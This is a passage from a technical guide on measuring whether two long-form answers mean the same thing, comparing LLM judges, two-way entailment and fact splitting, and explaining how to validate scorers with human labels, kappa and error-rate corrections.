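Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on about 1,400 comparisons sampled from *LFQA-HP-1M*. The judges saw a question and two long answers, without a reference, and predicted which answer people preferred. All three were right 68–69% of the time. A simple statistical model based on nine features, such as completeness and coherence, was right 68% of the time.

Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy only slightly, raising it by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and lowering it by 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout. The share of individual verdicts that change is a more useful measure, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy figure. If swapping turned 10% of the verdicts from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, although a fifth of the verdicts depended on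 the order.

When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases, or 59%. The share was 57% for Gemini and 54% for Llama. This suggests a bias toward longer answers, but its size also depends on how often people preferred the shorter answer. If people usually preferred the longer one, random errors would mostly favour short answers, and the true bias would be larger than it looks.

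The judges were sometimes inconsistent across three answers, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate of such cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama and 15.3% for Gemini. Changing individual letters while keeping the text readable lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11% of its original value, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it by about 3%. Jahan and colleagues chose both kinds of edit because they fooled a smaller model, so ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm.

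These tests measured preference, and length may have less effect on a judge that checks an answer against a reference. The precautions are still easy to take. An evaluator can run each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers but keeping the reference labeled, and send the pair to a person if the verdicts differ.

### Entailment in both directions

Two-way entailment replaces the open-ended judgment with two narrower ones. A model assumes the first text is true and labels the second: entailment if it must also be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The program then swaps the texts and repeats the test. The model can be an LLM or a smaller classifier trained for this task, called a natural language inference model.

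Under the strict rule of Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues, both labels must be entailment. Under the looser rule in *BALAR*, one is enough if the other is not contradiction. On the drug question, a model that made no mistakes would give these results:

| Candidate | Does the reference entail it? | Does it entail the reference? | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | entailment | entailment | same | same |
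| Warning left out | entailment | neutral | different | same |
| Dizziness added | neutral | entailment | different | same |
| "All adults" | neutral | entailment | different | same |
| "Take it once a day, with food" | neutral | neutral | different | different |
| Reversal | contradiction | contradiction | different | different |

The dizziness answer contains everything in the reference, so it entails the reference. But the reference doesn't mention dizziness, so it doesn't entail the longer answer, and that direction is labeled neutral. The pair fails because of that one label, even though the patient loses no information.

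This is more likely with longer answers. Suppose two answers make the same main points and each adds five background details. If each detail has an independent 90% chance of appearing in the other answer, all ten details match in only about 35% of such pairs (0.9¹⁰), and the strict rule would reject the other 65%.

Even for single sentences, the strict rule is narrower than what people mean by a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that annotators found entailment in both directions in only 64% of the pairs they considered paraphrases. They found it in one direction in 28% and in neither direction in 8%. Of the pairs with two-way entailment, 94% were also paraphrases. Passing the strict rule is therefore good evidence that two sentences are equivalent, but failing it is weak evidence that they differ.

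In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a broadcaster's digital service launched, and it answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain, although the exact day probably did not matter for the question.

The looser rule avoids such false mismatches but lets through the missing warning and the overclaim about "all adults". The labels cannot separate harmless differences from serious ones, because dizziness and "all adults" produce the same pair of labels. The neutral label is especially uninformative. According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), it covers both unrelated texts and texts that only add more specific detail, and annotators agree on it less than on the other two labels.

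Yotkova and colleagues tried turning the labels into a score. Their method, CAP, first rewrites each answer together with the question as a statement. For each direction it adds the probability of entailment to 0.3 times the probability of neutral. It then gives a weight of 0.85 to the direction from reference to candidate and 0.15 to the reverse. If the entailment model is certain of its labels, the drug answers score as follows:

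- Warning left out: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895
- Dizziness added: 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405

The answer without the safety warning scores more than twice as high as the complete one. In tests on short answers, CAP ranked the better of two answers higher 78% of the time overall, compared with 56% for BERTScore. But it had the same problem when one answer was correct with valid extras and the other was only partial, ranking them as the taxonomy requires just 16% of the time.

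Most of this comes from the weights, which the team chose to give the best overall ranking. They also tried a setting that gave 0.3 to the first direction, 0.7 to the second and no credit for neutral. With those weights, the formula would give 0.3 to the answer missing the warning and 0.7 to the dizziness answer. The rank correlation with the intended order fell only from 0.59 to 0.54, a small loss for an evaluator who cares most about omissions.

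Errors by the entailment model add to these problems. Kuhn and colleagues note that their program sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so a group can depend on which answers the program compares. A larger model may not help much with grouping. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), an LLM and a dedicated entailment model were tested on questions whose answers did not all mean the same thing. Both scored 0.84 for agreement with a person's groupings, where 1 means identical groups.

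CAP also limits answer length, because its entailment model accepts only 512 tokens for both texts together, or roughly 190 words per answer. Rewriting adds errors too. In a manual check, 32.9% of the rewritten statements based on questions with introductory context were failures, and another 9.6% had changed the meaning.

### Splitting answers into facts

Because long answers can agree in part, Farquhar and colleagues split their biographies into factual claims, 150 in total for 21 people, before testing for entailment. Yotkova and colleagues likewise suggest scoring smaller units to fix the problem with partial answers. For comparing two answers, the procedure would be:

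1. Split each answer into statements that make one claim each and can be understood alone.
2. Using the question, mark which statements are relevant and which are essential.
3. Check each reference fact against the full candidate, and label it supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Check each candidate fact against the full reference in the same way.
5. Report the share of facts supported in each direction, and list contradictions separately.

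The drug reference contains two facts: the drug lowers blood pressure in most adults, and it should not be taken during pregnancy. These are the results for the usual candidates:

| Candidate | Reference facts covered | Candidate facts supported | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | no |
| Warning left out | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | no |
| Dizziness added | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | no |
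| "All adults" | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | no |
| Reversal | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | yes |

For grading, a candidate should cover every essential reference fact and contradict none. The reference cannot show whether the candidate's additions are true, so someone has to check them another way. That check should also catch "all adults", which looks like an ordinary addition in the table. For a consistency check, both columns should be complete for the relevant facts.

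Contradictions need their own column because an average doesn't distinguish them from omissions. If a ten-point answer matches the reference on nine points and contradicts it on the tenth, its coverage is 90%, the same as for an answer that leaves the tenth point out.

Counting every fact equally can also give a worse answer a higher score. Suppose the drug reference had three more facts about how the drug relaxes blood vessels. A candidate that omitted only the pregnancy warning would cover four of five facts, or 80%. One that gave both points the patient needs but omitted the three about blood vessels would cover only 40%. Step 2 prevents this, but it relies on the same judgment of relevance that people find difficult.

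The number of facts also depends on the splitter. "Lowers blood pressure in most adults" could be one fact, or two if the splitter separates what the drug does from whom it works for. Counting it as two would raise the reversal's coverage from 1 of 2 to 2 of 3 without any change in the answer. An evaluator should use the same splitter for every answer and treat small differences in coverage as noise.

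### Facts that lose their context

A fact can change meaning when a program extracts it from an answer. "If you are pregnant, stop taking the drug" could lose its condition and become "stop taking the drug", which would be bad advice for everyone else. "Take ibuprofen or paracetamol" might become two instructions, to take ibuprofen and to take paracetamol. The first half of "Some websites call the drug safe in pregnancy, but it is not" gives the opposite message on its own.

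Splitting can also remove the relation between facts. One answer might include the instruction "stop the old drug before starting the new one", and another "start the new drug before stopping the old one". If the splitter reduces both to "stop the old drug" and "start the new drug", the instructions match. As with shortening, a later check that uses only the resulting facts cannot recover the difference.

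A splitter should therefore replace pronouns with names and keep conditions, sources, alternatives and order with the facts they affect. Farquhar and colleagues restored some context by having a model write questions to which each claim could be the answer. They then compared new answers to those questions, so each comparison stayed on one subject.

Another option is to use larger units. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks the factual accuracy of research reports one whole sentence at a time, with the full report as context, to avoid errors from imperfect splitting. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or unresolved, the whole sentence gets that label. On the paper's own benchmark, its checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older method that splits text into claims. But the checker also searches more widely and uses whole documents rather than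 short search results, so the gain does not show that splitting caused SAFE's errors.

Checking whole sentences can also miss detail. The drug reference is a single sentence, so a sentence-level check would flag the reversal but not show that half of it was right. A reasonable compromise is to check small facts while giving the model both full answers, so it can look up the surrounding text.

### Choosing a method

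For two answers with ten facts each, splitting the answers into facts takes two model calls, and checking the facts takes another 20 if each gets its own call. Comparing 1,000 such pairs therefore takes 22,000 calls, while an LLM judge that sees each pair in both orders needs 2,000. Checking several facts in one call takes fewer calls, but brings back some of the risk that the model overlooks one.

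| Method | Work per pair | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | One call, or two with the order swapped | Paraphrases and equivalence that depends on the question | Single points in long answers; ties; effects of order and length on its own verdict |
| Two-way entailment | Two runs, often of a small model | Contradictions, and whether a difference is an omission or an addition | Whether an omission or addition matters; text beyond a small model's limit |
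| Fact splitting | Two splits and one check per fact | Which point is missing, added or contradicted | Relations between facts; conditions lost in splitting |

None of these studies compared all three methods on the same long answers, so the choice is based more on their known weaknesses than on a measured ranking. For most grading, an LLM judge that lists its findings point by point is the sensible default. Two-way entailment suits large grouping jobs in which each answer makes a single claim. Fact splitting is worth the extra work when missing a condition could do harm, or when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers.

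## How to test a scorer before relying on it

Published accuracy figures for scorers come from other people's questions, answers and definitions of equivalence. An evaluator can measure the error rate on a new set of answers with a few hundred hand-labelled pairs:

1. Write down what counts as equivalent, with examples of hard cases.
2. Draw pairs from the answers the scorer will face, covering every model, the full range of lengths, and both high and low scores.
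3. Have two people label each pair without seeing the scorer's verdict or each other's labels.
4. Measure how well the two people agree, then settle their disagreements to get one label per pair.
5. Compare these labels with the scorer's verdicts, counting false matches and false mismatches separately.
6. Repeat the count for each length band and each model.
7. If the scorer compares shortened answers, label the short versions too.

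### The rule and the sample

Disagreement between labellers often comes from gaps in the rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three LLMs graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. The LLMs agreed with each other much more than the examiners did, but the gap came from three answers on points that the written rules did not cover. On the other 12, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to read the disputed pairs before blaming the labellers.

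An evaluator who then revises the rule needs new pairs for the final test. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* developed its marking criteria on 50 samples and tested the judge on 50 others.

Sampling separately from the pairs a scorer accepts and the pairs it rejects ensures enough pairs of both kinds, but it distorts the error rates unless the evaluator weights the results. Suppose a scorer accepts 900 of 1,000 pairs and rejects 100, and people label 50 from each group. They agree with 48 of the acceptances and 45 of the rejections. In this sample, the scorer accepts 48 of 53 equivalent pairs (91%) and rejects 45 of 47 different pairs (96%). When the evaluator scales these results up to all 1,000 pairs, the scorer accepts an estimated 864 of 874 equivalent pairs (99%) but rejects only 90 of 126 different pairs (71%).

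### How well people agree

Raw agreement can look high when nearly all pairs have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses the two labels. Suppose two people agree on 84 of 100 pairs, and each calls 70 pairs equivalent. By chance they would both say "equivalent" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "different" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so pₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.62. If each had called 90 pairs equivalent, pₑ would be 0.82, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.11.

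A low kappa between people means that the rule is unclear or the task is hard, and no scorer can agree well with all of them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore compares an LLM's average kappa with three people against the 0.801 that people reach with each other. It doesn't rely on correlation alone, because a judge that scores every answer one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score.

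Judges that give scores should be tested on the scale they will use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six LLMs score 150 items on three scales. The two groups agreed most on the scale of 0 to 5 and least on the scale of 0 to 10.

### Two kinds of error

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a full table of errors for GPT-4o as a judge of free-text answers about Korean fire-safety law. The judge compared each answer with an official one, and two people checked its verdicts:

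| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but it rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted only 3% of the incorrect ones. It would therefore report an accuracy of 62.1% when the true figure was 72.0%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required.

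Other judges err in the opposite direction, so an evaluator can't assume which way a judge will err. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had an LLM check free-form answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against lists of criteria. The LLM's most common error was to mark a criterion as met when people said it was not.

One human grader is not enough to show whether a scorer is too strict or too lenient. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a certified human grader gave models' essay answers 5.6 points more on average than an LLM did. Without a second human grader, it is unclear how much of that gap came from the LLM being strict and how much from the person being lenient.

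### Length bands

Testing each length band separately matters because the effect of length is hard to predict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divided the texts in six datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, peaked in the second quarter on a fourth, and showed no consistent decline on the other two. Most of these judges were rating quality rather than equivalence, but the results still suggest that one dataset's length trend may not hold on another.

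Each band needs enough pairs with the same meaning and enough with different meanings. If a scorer makes no false matches on 30 pairs with different meanings, its actual false-match rate could still be almost 10%, because a scorer with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none. An evaluator with few labels should use two or three wide bands.

### Finding errors caused by shortening

When a scorer sees only short versions, a wrong verdict can come from the shortener or from the matching. Labels for both versions separate the two:

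| People on full answers | People on short versions | Scorer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| different | same | same | Shortening removed the difference |
| different | different | same | The scorer missed the difference |
| same | different | different | Shortening created a difference |
| same | same | different | The scorer missed the equivalence |
| different | same | different | Two errors cancelled out |

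Different people should label the short versions, since anyone who has read the full answers may fill in what is missing.

Suppose the scorer is wrong on 30 of 200 pairs, 22 because of shortening and 8 because of matching, and is right on another 4 only because a shortening error and a matching error cancelled out. Perfect matching of the shortened answers would fix the 8 but get the 4 wrong, leaving 26 errors. The evaluator should improve the shortener first, or stop shortening.

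### Edits with known verdicts

A random sample may contain few reversed meanings or changed numbers. An evaluator can create such cases by editing real answers in ways that have a known effect:

| Edit | Example | Grading against the reference | Checking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Most grown-ups see their readings fall…" | pass | same |
| "Not" removed | "…it should be taken during pregnancy" | fail | different |
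| Number changed | "Once a day" becomes "twice a day" | fail | different |
| Condition dropped | The pregnancy warning left out | fail | different |
| True detail added | "It can also cause dizziness" | pass | depends on the written rule |
| False detail added | "It also cures diabetes" | fail | different |
| Repetition | The whole answer given twice | pass, unless the rule forbids padding | same |

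(Repetition alone was enough to distort detector scores in *The Illusion of Progress*.)

The table needs both harmful and harmless edits, because a scorer that rejects everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones. Similarly, some of the 34 edit templates in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) should lower a score, and others should leave it unchanged.

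A scorer's sensitivity to an edit can also depend on where the edit is. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that one metric, MAUVE, was insensitive to errors at the beginning or middle of a text. The evaluator should therefore try the same edit in the first, middle and last paragraphs of a long answer.

A scorer that detects one type of edit can still miss others. The metrics that Anschütz and colleagues trained to detect negation still failed to detect swapped words, so it would be useful to add a test to the table that swaps two names or roles. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) suggests another test, adding negation words that do not change the correct verdict. This catches scorers that treat any extra "not" as a contradiction.

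The evaluator should report a pass rate for each type of edit, using the same cut-off as in the real evaluation. Someone also has to read the edited answers, because a long answer may state a condition twice and keep its meaning when an edit removes one mention. The pass rates show which errors the scorer misses, but not how often those errors occur in real answers.

### Correcting a rate

The labelled sample can also correct an overall figure, such as the share of answers that match their references. Let θ be the true share of equivalent pairs, q₁ the share of equivalent pairs that the scorer recognises (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of different pairs that it recognises (its specificity). The scorer also wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the different pairs, so the total share it accepts is:

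p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction first published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a scorer accepts 60% of pairs, and on the labelled sample it accepts 90% of equivalent pairs and rejects 80% of different ones. The estimated share of equivalent pairs is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40/0.70, or 57%. In 1,000 pairs, about 571 would be equivalent and 429 different. The scorer would accept 514 of the equivalent pairs and 86 of the different ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

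The raw figure is too high here, but it would be too low if the true share of equivalent pairs were above 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this threshold, θ = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which depends on the scorer's q₀ and q₁. If the true share were 90%, this scorer would report 83%.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates too. With n scored pairs, m₁ labelled equivalent pairs and m₀ labelled different pairs, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

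Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 scored pairs and 50 labelled pairs of each kind, the 95% interval around 57% is about 11 percentage points either way. Scoring a million more pairs would narrow it only to about 10 points, but labelling 200 of each kind would narrow it to 6.5. If the two recognition rates add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is almost useless.

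The correction also assumes that the recognition rates from the labelled pairs hold for all the others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied rates from 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. An impossible result, such as a negative share of pairs with the same meaning, is a sign that the assumption has failed. For example, a scorer that wrongly accepts 20% of different pairs should accept at least 20% of any set, so if it accepts only 15%, the formula gives a negative share.

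### How a scorer can misrank two models

The assumption is most dangerous when an evaluator compares models, since a scorer may recognise one model's correct answers more easily than another's. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the scorer rejects 90% of wrong answers from both. It recognises 95% of right answers from the terse model but only 60% from the wordy one. Their scores are:

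- **Terse model:** 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61%
- **Wordy model:** 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 40%

The 21-point gap comes entirely from the scorer, and testing on more questions would only make the gap look more certain. Even if the wordy model answered every question correctly, it would score 60% and still rank below the terse one.

Correcting each score with that model's own recognition rates brings both scores back to 60%. But if the evaluator pools the labels and uses the average rate of 77.5% for both models, the corrected scores are 76% and 44%, and the gap grows to 31 points.

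Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, as judge, gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared recognition rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
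| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model's own answers, then adjusts for the difference between the scorer's acceptance rates on those labelled answers and on the full set. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

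The judge's two recognition rates added up to only 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting the excess over 1 for each model, and the difference between models, before trusting any correction. A correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the difference between the rates could have been zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points.

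### A check on 400 short answers

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) followed much of this procedure for short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers from itself and GPT-4o on five sets of questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and reading comprehension. For each model and question set, the researchers sampled 20 answers that the grader had accepted and 20 that it had rejected, 400 in all. Two people compared these with the reference answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.

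The two people agreed on 97.5% of answers (kappa of 0.95). The grader agreed with one of them on 98.8% (0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (0.93), and it showed no sign of favouring its own answers. This is strong evidence that it can grade short answers about as well as a person. The two people agreed less on one question set, HotpotQA, which accounted for six of their ten disagreements and had a kappa of 0.85.

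The result does not apply to long answers, because a short answer usually has only one point to match. The study also used long answers, with about 32 claims each, and the same model checked every claim against a Wikipedia article, but the 400 included nothing from the long answers. If the model's verdict on each claim were right 98.8% of the time, with independent errors, all 32 verdicts would be right for only 68% of answers. At 96.2%, the figure would be 29%.

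Checks on longer answers have found weaker agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two people checked the verdicts GPT-4o gave on 235 responses when using a prompt designed for verbose answers. Santos and colleagues compared 200 verdicts, each on a single criterion, from 55 exam answers.

| Check | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and each person |
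|---|---|---|
| Short answers (Chauhan and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.93 |
| Verbose answers (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*) | 0.92 | 0.81 and 0.73 |
| Free-form exam answers (Santos and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |

Length is not the only possible cause of the gap, because the judges, questions and sampling also differ. The 400-answer check used equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, which put chance agreement at about 50%, whereas the exam figures imply about 69%. At 50%, the exam judge's raw agreement of 89.5% and 87.0% would have given kappas of 0.79 and 0.74, so the difference in chance agreement explains only part of the gap.

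### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes results based on a scorer should state:

- the definition of equivalence, and whether it is one-way or symmetric
- the scorer's version, prompt, scale and cut-off, and any shortening step
- how many pairs people labelled, how they chose them, and whether the labellers could see the scorer's verdicts
- the agreement between the labellers before they settled their differences
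- false matches and false mismatches as counts, for each length band and each model
- the pass rate for each type of edit
- how many outputs failed, for example because a text was too long or the judge refused, and how they counted
- whether the headline figure is raw or corrected, and whether the correction used separate labels for each model
- a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in the labelled sample as well as in the scored answers

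If the scorer treats the compared models differently, or its error rates are too uncertain to tell, the evaluator should publish the scores without a ranking.
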